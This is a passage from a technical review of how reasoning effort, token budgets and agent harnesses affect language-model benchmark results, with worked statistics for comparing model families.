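In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked models factual questions from SimpleQA and FRAMES without letting them search. SimpleQA questions mostly require a single obscure fact, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. FRAMES questions require combining facts, such as naming the Pink Floyd album released in the year Picasso died. The next table compares the models' accuracy with no reasoning and with a small amount.

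| Model | SimpleQA, off to on | FRAMES, off to on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% to 41.4% | 14.6% to 64.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% to 22.1% | 22.0% to 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% to 22.4% | 16.9% to 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% to 25.9% | 50.4% to 52.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% to 3.3% | 8.3% to 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% to 3.4% | 8.6% to 18.3% |

Every model except Claude gained more from extra reasoning on FRAMES, whose questions have to be worked out, than on SimpleQA. The two Qwen3 models gained nothing on SimpleQA, probably because they didn't know the answers.

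Much of GPT-5's 50-point gain from reasoning on FRAMES came from answering more questions, so it overstates the difference between model families. The researchers told most models to answer only when sure. GPT-5 declined 75% of the FRAMES questions without reasoning and 20% with it. Among the questions it did answer, the share it got right rose by 23 points, from 58% to 81%. Claude Sonnet 4 declined over 80% of questions under the same instruction, so the researchers removed the instruction for Claude, which then answered 92% of FRAMES questions even without reasoning.

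GPT-5 mini is a fairer comparison, because the researchers dropped the instruction for it too. It still gained 25 points on FRAMES against Claude's 2.4, so there is probably still a real difference between the two models. Without thinking, Claude scored 50%, more than twice as high as any other model. This would make sense if Claude reasons in its visible answers, which the prompt allowed.

Once reasoning was on, more of it rarely helped. o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy. Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points when its reasoning nearly tripled. Some models also gave more wrong answers, which a benchmark that counts only correct answers would not show. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 25 points from low to high effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer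 at low effort. In one trace, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was incorrect.

Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with information theory. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ its final answer. Then

$$I(A;\hat{R}\mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p}\mid c)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model already held, however long it reasons. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, the chance of an error is at least

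$$1 - \frac{I(A;\hat{p}\mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

With 1,000 possible answers and a model that knows nothing relevant, that is at least 90%. The bound doesn't rule out gains when a model has learned a fact but fails to retrieve it at first. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA doubled with reasoning on, so reasoning can sometimes help recall.

The 2026 revision of the study includes a more direct test on 200 difficult research questions. With a search tool, raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort increased its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. The model and the questions were the same, so access to information made the difference. Access doesn't guarantee a gain, though, since GPT-5 had web access in FutureSearch's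 test and did slightly worse at high effort.

### Availability of a check

A programming task often comes with a few example inputs and outputs, so a model can test its program before submitting it. Yang and colleagues measured how much this helps on 100 such tasks, with five low-cost models each writing three programs per task. Choosing the program that passed the most examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 376 when the model made the choice itself.

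Most of that gap came from cases in which the model returned no usable choice. When the researchers submitted the first available program in those cases, the model's total rose to 437. This reduced the examples' advantage over the model's own judgment from 77 submissions to about 16.

Reviewing its own work helped DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on mathematics problems but hurt it on app tasks. It solved two more of 60 mathematics problems when it criticized and revised its answers. On 160 app tasks, it solved 55 when it reviewed its progress every two steps, and 78 when it didn't. Feedback alone was not enough to make reviewing help on the app tasks, where the apps reported the result of each action but the agent couldn't undo a mistake.

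The UK's AI Security Institute also found weak gains on tasks with weak feedback, but there are clear exceptions. Qwen3 gained most on AIME, which provides no feedback, perhaps because a model can check algebra by redoing it. LSAT logic questions are another exception without feedback. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, agents could get feedback by running code, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gained nothing from higher effort.

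### Planning and precise action

Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, placed agents in simulated homes. After each move the agent received a new image and chose its next command, such as turning right by 15 degrees. The researchers tested four skills separately:

- perception, or listing the objects in view and where they are
- planning, with ready-made commands for walking to objects
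- alignment, or turning until an object is at the center of the view
- navigation, or walking to within a meter of a visible object

Peng and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 to think before each action. Thinking improved perception and planning but reduced success at alignment and navigation. They suggest that, for both models, too much reasoning complicates simple movements.

The evidence that precise action is the cause is weak. Ku lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as a model whose thinking users can't turn off, so the half of the experiment that used it may have compared less thinking with more. In the main results, OpenAI's o3, which always reasons, did best at both alignment (64%) and navigation (63%). Every model gained from reasoning in the robot study described earlier, which also required careful movement.

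The evidence that reasoning helps with planning is better. The Qwen3 study built a system in which a planner model divided up the work and passed it to sub-agents that searched the web, ran code or read files. The study switched thinking on separately for the planner and the sub-agents. These are the results on the 165 GAIA questions when the planner and sub-agents all used Qwen3-8B.

| Where thinking was on | GAIA accuracy |
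|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12.7% |
| Sub-agents only | 15.8% |
| Planner only | 23.0% |
| Planner and sub-agents | 24.8% |

Thinking in the planner alone produced most of the gain. Adding it to the sub-agents as well solved only three more questions, a difference that may be chance. Across all five benchmarks, a thinking planner made fewer than half as many tool calls and took only 0.6 seconds longer per question. Thinking in the sub-agents alone added 6.1 seconds.

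Extra reasoning can also make a plan clearer without making it more correct. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one of Google's open Gemma models planned work for several agents in industrial maintenance. Across 40 scenarios, thinking raised the model's clarity score from 61% to 92% and cut hallucinations from 12% to 5%. Its scores for retrieving the right data and using the agents in the right order did not change.

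### When longer reasoning goes wrong

None of the four moderators explains why reasoning would hurt on a very easy question. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find such cases. One question is how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. The answer is two, but the question also includes a riddle about the probability that the fruits are particular varieties.

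With no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% when the distraction was Python code. It would find the simple answer, then return to the irrelevant details and try to use them. With more reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the riddles and improved on the questions with code, though it started from a lower accuracy on those.

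o3 had a different weakness. When the researchers worded a trivial question like a famous paradox, o3 tried to solve the paradox. It did better when irrelevant text made the paradox harder to recognize. The paper lists this among the failures of longer reasoning, but o3's accuracy on these questions was fairly stable between its shorter and longer responses. The evidence that length caused the failure is therefore weaker than for Claude.

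The comparison between the families is also uneven. Gema and colleagues tested Claude from no reasoning upwards, but they could test the o-series models only from low effort upwards because those models can't turn reasoning off. Some of Claude's decline may fall in the range where o3 couldn't be tested. On the riddles, o3 also wrote less reasoning than Claude.

The families looked more alike on other tasks. In logic puzzles with many clues, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all did worse in their longer responses when the models determined the length themselves. The longest traces contained more second-guessing and untargeted exploration. The length may be a symptom of failure, since a model that is stuck will write more before it answers. The decline was weaker and less consistent when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

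More information can prevent some of these failures. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Opus 4 at first relied mostly on study hours, the best predictor, but with longer reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely corrected this. Since the task and the model were the same, this result, like the search experiment, suggests that reasoning needs good evidence.

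Researchers have since found similar declines in other models. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant documents, old chats or misleading text to 11 benchmarks. With these distractions, accuracy fell as models used more reasoning tokens. Tools improved results on clean inputs but worsened them on noisy ones, which matters for agents because their context fills with search results and old outputs.

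Lee and colleagues found that distractions hurt some models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose average score fell from 72.0 to 50.2 with misleading text. So OpenAI's models don't all resist distraction. But the study included no Claude models and nothing from GPT-5 onwards, so it can't show whether the contrast between Claude and o3 persists in newer generations.

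## How the harness and the token budget change the effect

An agent's harness affects what text is in its context and how long it can work before it has to stop. Both can change the measured effect of reasoning even when the model, the task and the effort setting stay the same. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, changing only the harness moved Claude Opus 4's GAIA score by 27 points with reasoning off. If two families run in different harnesses, or if only one of them reaches a shared limit, a measured difference between them could disappear in another setup.

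### One limit for reasoning and answer

In many models, a single output limit covers both the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the output ends before the answer. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. With a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 93.1% of the problems without thinking and 56.9% with thinking. With a limit of 256 tokens, the figures were 87.5% and 18.0%.

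The model reasoned well when it had room to finish. At 512 tokens, it completed 37.4% of its thinking responses, and 99.0% of those were right. For the others, the researchers extracted an answer from the unfinished text, and 31.8% of those answers were right. The overall accuracy at a limit of $b$ tokens is

$$\text{Acc}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + (1 - F(b))\,\alpha_t$$

where $F(b)$ is the share of responses that finish, $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy of finished responses and $\alpha_t$ is the accuracy of unfinished ones. With the measured values, that is 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. If both accuracies stayed the same, the model would have to finish about 91% of its responses to match its score without thinking. The 99% probably flatters reasoning, since the responses that finish early tend to be on easy problems.

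On GSM8K, thinking caught up with answering directly only at a limit of 2,048 tokens. On the harder problems of MATH-500, thinking still scored 54.8% at that limit, compared with 68.4% without it. Doubling the limit raised the thinking score to 71.0%. Setting separate token limits for the reasoning and the answer raised it to 74.0%, because the model could then answer from whatever reasoning it had written.

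A shared token limit most hurts the models that reason at the greatest length. At 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B finished only 0.7% of its thinking responses, and thinking lowered its score from 95.5% to 18.4%. Qwen3-8B, which belongs to an older generation, lost less. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to model size, but the change of generation fits these results better, because the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B lost just as much as Qwen3.5-27B.

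Switching reasoning on without raising the token limit can make results worse. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) switched it on for Qwen3 models and changed nothing else, and results got worse on three of six datasets, mostly because the models reached the token limit before answering. Above a certain point, raising the limit further stops helping. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another of its tests, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens improved none of 1,319 answers and harmed one.

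The token limit can also differ by family within one benchmark. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to translate a logic textbook into the formal language Lean. Most models had 32,768 tokens to share between reasoning and answer, while Claude Opus and Sonnet had 16,384 for each. The totals are the same, but GPT-5.4 could reason for almost twice as long as Claude. Claude's reasoning, however, could not use up the tokens reserved for its answer.

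With thinking on, the share of items translated correctly rose from 16.8% to 17.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 15.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 15.4% to 16.3% for GPT-5.4. It rose from 10.3% to 17.6% for GLM-5.2, which had the same limit as GPT-5.4. The limits may have had little to do with these differences, but checking this would require knowing how many outputs each limit cut short.

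### High-effort runs that run out of time

Agents usually have a limit on the whole run as well, in minutes, tokens or steps. Higher effort makes runs longer, so more of them reach the limit. In the following invented example, two models each succeed on 60% of the runs they finish at low effort and 75% at high effort, and any run that reaches the limit fails. The only difference is that Model A works more slowly than Model B at high effort.

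| | Finished at low effort | Finished at high effort | Success at low effort | Success at high effort | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 30-minute limit | 95% | 70% | 57.0% | 52.5% | −4.5 |
| Model B, 30-minute limit | 95% | 90% | 57.0% | 67.5% | +10.5 |
| Either model, two-hour limit | 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 75.0% | +15.0 |

With the shorter limit, high effort appears to help one family and harm the other. This result is useful to a buyer who has only 30 minutes, but it doesn't show which model reasons better. The example assumes that slow runs are as likely to succeed as fast ones. In practice, slow runs are often on harder tasks, so fewer of them would succeed under a longer limit than in the example.

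LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, saw a loss similar to Model A's in one of its tests. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how the company tuned its coding agent on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, using GPT-5.2-Codex throughout. These are the four scores in the post.

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Original harness | 52.8% |
| Xhigh effort throughout | 53.9% |
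| High effort throughout | 63.6% |
| Xhigh for planning and checking, high in between | 66.5% |

Trivedy attributes the low score at xhigh to timeouts. Terminal-Bench has strict time limits, and more reasoning could more than double the tokens and time a run needed. The tests by Sun and colleagues also had fixed time limits, which may be part of why GPT-5.6 Sol lost three tasks between high and xhigh.

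It is tempting to read the rise from 53.9% to 66.5% as the benefit of reasoning at the right moments. But LangChain also changed much of the harness on the way to its final score:

- New instructions told the model to plan, build, test its work against the task and fix any errors.
- A checklist stopped the agent when it tried to finish and reminded it to check its work.
- The harness gave the agent a map of its directories and the available tools at the start.
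- Warnings about the remaining time pushed the agent to finish and start checking.
- After repeated edits to one file, a message suggested a different approach.

Trivedy doesn't say which of these were in place for the runs that used xhigh or high effort throughout. The time warnings matter especially, because timeouts lowered the xhigh score. Trivedy also reports that trial runs with different divisions of reasoning showed no large differences. The final setup beat constant high effort by 2.9 points, or fewer than three tasks. So the test is reasonable evidence that constant xhigh effort can hurt performance under a time limit, but it offers hardly any evidence that xhigh effort is best used for planning and checking.

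A harness can also make a model slow. *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor* (Compagna, 2026) reports a test by the security company Endor Labs in which Sonnet 5 produced working code on 83.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 63.1% in the code editor Cursor. Compagna attributes almost the whole gap to low throughput and timeouts when Cursor ran this model, not to worse reasoning. Other models that Endor Labs ran in both harnesses had usually done better in Cursor. If Sonnet 5 had been tested at different effort levels in Cursor, it would already have been short of time before any effort was added.

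### Whether earlier reasoning stays in view

At each step, the harness sends the model a history that may or may not include the reasoning from earlier steps. Without that reasoning, the model can still read its past actions and their results, but it has to work out again why it took those actions.

The two best-known measurements of how much performance drops when earlier reasoning is removed differ by a factor of ten. Cursor found a 30% drop for GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's coding version of GPT-5, on Cursor's own benchmark. It compares this with the 3% drop that OpenAI observed for GPT-5 on SWE-bench. The two tests used different models and different benchmarks, and either could explain the gap. Cursor considers the loss serious enough to have added alerts to make sure its software always passes the reasoning on.

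Some models seem to depend much less on old reasoning. In Mouseli and Moayedi's lock experiments, two small Qwen models got most of the benefit from the reasoning written just before each action. If GPT-5-Codex depends on its old reasoning and Qwen doesn't, a harness that discards old reasoning would make extra reasoning look less useful for GPT-5-Codex than it is. High effort could be affected more than low effort, because the model would lose more reasoning.

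### A test of five choices at once

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning with other parts of an agent's setup. The agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, such as one that uses a galaxy's image to estimate how far away it is. The study varied five parts of the setup and ran every combination of the settings in this table (a full factorial design).

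| Part of the setup | Settings |
|---|---|
| Information | none; the name of the right specialist model; also how to run it; also a full recipe for the task |
| Reasoning | none; written at each step, then discarded; written and kept |
| Checking | no instruction; a request to check the answer; also to report the expected score and evidence; also not to submit without a convincing check |
| Time | 5, 10 or 20 minutes |
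| Model | small, medium or large Qwen3.5 |

That makes 432 combinations. The main experiment ran each one five times on each of four tasks, for 8,640 runs. Repeating the grid with two other models, and with an added checking tool, brought the total to 18,240 runs.

On three tasks the specialist was better than the language model alone. There the score was the share of that gap the agent closed:

$$G = \frac{S - B}{R - B}$$

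where $S$ is the agent's result, $B$ the language model's result without tools and $R$ the specialist's. The next table gives the size of each effect, which is the difference between the best and worst average score across a row's settings, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of repeated runs.

| Part of the setup | DNA classification | Galaxy distances | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
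| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Checking | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Reasoning ranked third on all three tasks, with effects of 0.17 to 0.30 standard deviations. After accounting for the other choices, it explained about 1% of the variation in scores, while information explained 26% to 41%. A user of these agents would have gained far more from describing the task properly than from changing how the model reasoned.

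These numbers are limited evidence about effort. The reasoning settings run from none to kept, so they don't correspond to low and high effort. The effect size is a range, which can't be negative, so it doesn't show which setting did best. The scores cover only runs that finished, about 81%. If reasoning made some runs too slow to finish, the effect sizes would not include that harm.

Among runs with reasoning, keeping old reasoning rather than discarding it made a difference of 0.03 to 0.12 standard deviations for the medium Qwen model. The difference was 0.20 to 0.43 for Step-3.7-Flash, a model of similar size from another lab. The direction of these differences is again missing, but the two families seem to respond differently to whether the harness keeps old reasoning.

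Claude Sonnet 5 and the large Qwen model are the most relevant comparison for differences between model families. Reasoning had effects of similar size in both, at 0.22 to 0.37 for Claude and 0.23 to 0.47 for Qwen. Time had a much larger effect for Claude (1.59 to 1.88) than for Qwen (0.07 to 0.50). For Claude, time also had a larger effect than information on every task.

Claude took 3.6 steps per minute, compared with Qwen's 6.1, and spent 73% of its time waiting for code to run, so faster text generation doesn't explain Claude's sensitivity to time. Whatever the cause, a short time limit in this comparison would put Claude at a disadvantage that has little to do with reasoning.

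The effect of one choice often depended on another. Raising the time limit from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the small Qwen model's average score by 0.07 and raised the large one's by 0.03, although both finished more often. Part of the small model's drop came from weak runs that now had time to submit an answer. It disappeared when Wiedmann and colleagues compared only combinations that finished at least three times at every time limit.

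The effect of extra time also depended on what the agent knew. On the galaxy task, agents that knew nothing about the specialist did worse with more time, perhaps because they kept using a bad approach. Agents that knew how to run the specialist did better with more time. With the full recipe, every finished run matched the specialist, and extra time changed nothing. More reasoning could plausibly work the same way, helping only agents that already have something useful to reason about, but Wiedmann and colleagues don't discuss any interactions involving reasoning.

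Telling agents to check their work had the smallest average effect and hardly changed what they did. Agents compared their answer with reference data in 19% of runs with no instruction and 22% with the strictest instruction. Giving them a tool that scored their current answer on request roughly tripled that share, and raised the medium Qwen model's score from 0.82 to 0.92 and Step-3.7-Flash's from 0.87 to 0.89. The tool used the true answers, which no real user has, so these gains are an upper bound. They suggest that when higher effort leads an agent to check more, the benefit depends on what the harness provides for checking.

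**Repeated runs.** Across the four tasks, 42% of the combinations finished in some of their five runs and not in others. Even among serious attempts that finished, only 46% of the variation in scores came from differences between combinations. The rest came from running the same combination again. That 46% is also the reliability of a single run, $\rho_1$, and the reliability of an average over $n$ runs is

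$$\rho_n = \frac{n\,\rho_1}{1 + (n-1)\,\rho_1}$$

Five runs give 0.81, just above the usual standard of 0.8, so Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs per combination. The number rises to about six if finished runs that made no serious attempt are included. Most of the effort comparisons described earlier used one to four runs.

### Token ceilings and effort settings

A token budget is a limit that has no effect until a run reaches it, while an effort setting changes how the model works from the first step. Both affect how much computing power an agent uses, and reports often treat them as the same thing.

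The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most extensive tests of how token budgets limit performance. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

AISI found that newer models gained more from larger token budgets on hacking tasks. It measured each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the strongest models' horizons from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend in horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so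 the apparent speed of progress depends on the budget used.

Low token limits affect long tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

These results don't measure the effect of effort, because AISI held effort constant. The technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), reports that the main tests used xhigh effort for three Claude models and high effort for three GPT models. Each call to a model could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens, whatever the budget for the whole run. The larger budgets allowed more steps and more attempts. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, and in one version of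 the test it received feedback on whether each was correct. The results therefore don't show that raising Claude's effort from medium to high in an ordinary coding session would produce a 25% gain.

Studying ceilings takes much less compute than studying effort, because it can reuse finished runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated what security agents would have scored if their runs had stopped at lower budgets. On the hacking challenges of Cybench, success rose with the budget. On a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some weaker runs. This method could be misleading if the agent is told its budget and would have worked faster under a smaller one. It can't be used to study effort, because a model at another effort setting would have taken different steps.

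An agent at high effort uses more tokens per step, so it reaches the same token limit after fewer steps. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a limit on turns or time can make performance appear to level off when the model could still improve. Researchers who find no gain from higher effort should therefore repeat the comparison with a higher limit to rule this out.

Model families may differ in how much they benefit from higher limits. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, limited agents to 15, 30 or 50 messages. Claude models gained most from the higher limits, while GPT models levelled off earlier. Sonnet 5 also improved substantially with extra time in the factorial test, although that test included no GPT model. If the pattern is general, tight limits understate Claude's ability more than GPT's.

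### Harnesses that suit one model

Labs build harnesses for their own models, such as Claude Code and Codex, and may train the models to use the tools in them. A shared harness could then favor whichever family was trained on tools more like the ones it provides. LangChain's test may have had a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% with an earlier version of the harness, and Trivedy attributes its lower score to LangChain having tuned the harness on GPT-5.2-Codex's mistakes but not on Claude's.

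But a lab's own harness isn't always better. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, compared those two harnesses with the general-purpose ones METR uses in its tests. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code, and GPT-5 did no better in Codex. METR's harnesses therefore didn't put either family at an obvious disadvantage, at least for those two models.

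The clearest evidence that a harness can change the size of a gain comes from a study of the gain from using a better model, rather than from more reasoning. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They measured the result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. For one part of the study, they ran GLM-5.3 Flash and the larger GLM-5.3 in three harnesses, 52 times in each.

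| Harness | GLM-5.3 Flash | GLM-5.3 | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.7361 | 0.7513 | 0.0152 |
| Hermes | 0.7379 | 0.7446 | 0.0067 |
| OpenCode | 0.7400 | 0.7455 | 0.0055 |

The larger model gained more than twice as much in pi as in either of the other harnesses. If all three gains were equal, differences this large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. The best harness was OpenCode for the smaller model and pi for the larger. On flights from a later year, pi still had the largest gain, but chance could explain its lead. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka noticed the pattern only after collecting the data.

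No run in this study set an effort level, and both GLM models reason at their highest setting by default, so whether the harness also changes the gain from extra reasoning is an open question. But if a harness can double the gain from a better model, it could easily do the same for extra reasoning. In that case, comparing Claude in Claude Code with GPT in Codex would measure differences between the harnesses as well as between the model families.

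A few runs would not settle it. One run of each GLM model in the same harness put the smaller one ahead 28% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate the number of runs needed in each group as

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\text{sd}^2}{\text{gap}^2}$$

where sd is the standard deviation between identical runs and the gap is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The average gain from the larger GLM model was 0.9 standard deviations, which takes about 21 runs of each model. The largest reasoning effect in the main factorial experiment was 0.30 standard deviations, and detecting it on a single task would take about 175 runs at each setting.

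## How to measure whether two families respond differently

The 175 runs per setting would be enough to detect the effect of reasoning in one model on one task. Showing that two families respond differently requires measuring the difference between two such effects, which is harder than measuring either one. Most published comparisons of reasoning effort are too small to measure this difference well.

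### Effort effects and interaction contrasts

Statisticians define an effect through potential outcomes, the results that the same unit would have under each treatment. Here the unit is a task and the treatments are effort settings. Let $p_{m,i}(e)$ be the chance that model $m$ solves task $i$ at effort setting $e$. Over $N$ tasks, the effort effect from low to high is

$$\tau_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p_{m,i}(\text{high}) - p_{m,i}(\text{low})\right]$$

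In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers never observe both outcomes for the same person. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a model can answer the same question many times independently, whereas people can't completely forget their previous thoughts. An evaluator can therefore run every task at both reasoning settings. Each run ends only in success or failure, however, so the evaluator can't directly observe the model's chance of success at either setting.

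The interaction contrast is the effort effect in family A minus the effort effect in family B:

$$\delta = \tau_A - \tau_B$$

On Terminal-Bench, for example, going from low to xhigh effort increased the number of tasks solved, out of 89, from 51 to 67 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 68 to 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated effects are 18.0 and 5.6 percentage points, so the interaction contrast (the difference between the two effects) is 12.4 points, with Claude gaining more.

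That contrast covers only two models, and each family has others. The three GPT-5.6 models gained 68, 37 and 20 points on DeepSWE, an average of 42. If they were a random sample of possible GPT models, the choice of models alone would give that average a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 14 points. They aren't, so this figure is only a rough guide. Reporting results for the named models is usually safer than claiming a result for the family.

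### The same treatment for both families

The effect of reasoning effort is a difference between two settings, and its size can depend heavily on which two are compared. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Sun and colleagues found that Inkling solved 28 of 44 tasks with reasoning off, 8 at low effort and 27 at high effort. It therefore lost one task going from off to high but gained 19 going from low to high. An evaluator who used the first comparison for one family and the second for another could report a 45-point difference between families even if both models were Inkling.

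*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* turned reasoning on for the Claude models but only increased it for o4-mini, which was already reasoning. Its results therefore can't give an interaction contrast, and more runs wouldn't change that.

Even when both families have the same named reasoning levels, whether they respond differently can depend on which two levels are compared. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results for each step from one level to the next.

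| Step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Sol minus Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none to low | +9 tasks | −16 | +25 |
| low to medium | 0 | +6 | −6 |
| medium to high | +8 | +6 | +2 |
| high to xhigh | −3 | +4 | −7 |

Extra effort helps Sol more on two of the steps and Sonnet 5 more on the other two. Apart from the first step, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Everything else about the run should stay the same, including the model. But Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name, and that resellers may serve differently compressed versions under one name. If an evaluator runs all the low-effort attempts one week and all the high-effort attempts the next, such a change would look like an effect of effort. Running both settings in random order over the same period protects against this. Moon also checked that every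 successful reply in the main test named the exact model requested.

### Four ways to match effort levels

The simplest method is to compare both families at the same named reasoning levels. This shows a buyer what happens after raising the setting from low to high, but the same step may add more reasoning in one family than in the other.

An evaluator could instead match the families by reasoning tokens, either choosing levels at which both use similar amounts or increasing both amounts by the same factor. But equal token counts don't guarantee equal work, and some labs don't disclose the counts. The DeepSWE records for Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, don't separate out its reasoning tokens. Since models write more on hard tasks, matching individual runs by length may also pair one family's easy tasks with the other's hard ones. Matching average use over the whole set of tasks avoids this.

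**By cost.** Buyers often care about what models achieve for equal spending, but prices change for reasons unrelated to reasoning. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, according to Kapoor and colleagues. The comparison also depends on what counts as cost. Sun and colleagues found that, on the DeepSWE tasks each model solved at every effort level, cost rose from low to xhigh by a factor of 4.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.20 for Claude Sonnet 5. When they included the user's waiting time, the factors were nearly equal, at 3.87 and 3.88.

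The most informative method is to run each family at every reasoning level and plot success against tokens or cost. Readers can compare the families at any budget that the curves all cover. This is expensive, though. The benchmark runs by Sun and colleagues cost $7,474 for eight models, even with only one run per agent task at each level. Each curve also has only a few points, and chance can shift any of them. Picking each family's best point afterwards exaggerates its performance, because the highest score is likely to be a lucky one.

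If measuring a full curve isn't practical, testing three effort levels per family is much better than testing two. With two, an evaluator can't distinguish a model that doesn't respond to effort from one whose performance has already levelled off.

### Significant in one family but not in the other

An effect that is statistically significant in family A but not in family B does not show that the families differ. Drawing that conclusion from separate tests is a common mistake, which Gelman and Stern explain in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

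Suppose higher effort raises family A's score by 25 points and family B's by 10, each with a standard error of 10. A's gain is 2.5 standard errors from zero and counts as significant, while B's is only 1 and does not. The difference is 15 points. If the two estimates are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14$$

The difference is therefore only about one standard error from zero, and chance could easily produce it.

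The SWE-Bench Pro leak is a real example of the same logic, although the treatment is closing the leak rather than raising effort. At the highest effort tested, closing it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 18.2 points (p = 0.008) and Inkling's by 11.4 points (p = 0.062). The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if closing the leak made no difference. Only Sol's loss is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but this doesn't show that Inkling had not depended on the leak, and Sun and colleagues, who report the losses and p-values, don't claim that it does. The two losses differ by 6.8 points, with a standard error of about 7.5, so these results don't show that the models responded differently.

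Very different p-values can be compatible with equal effects. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares two identical experiments, one with p = 0.005 and the other with p = 0.2. Their results differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, though most researchers would call the first strong evidence and ignore the second.

The mistake is common among trained scientists. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 neuroscience articles. Of those that compared two effects in this way, 78 tested the difference correctly and 79 did not.

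A contrast that isn't significant doesn't show that two families respond alike, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference. To show that they do, the evaluator should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, say 5 points, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. An effort study could do the same by running one setting twice, and finding an "effect" between the two runs would suggest a problem with the method.

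### How large the noise is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the basic calculation. If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, with one run each, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

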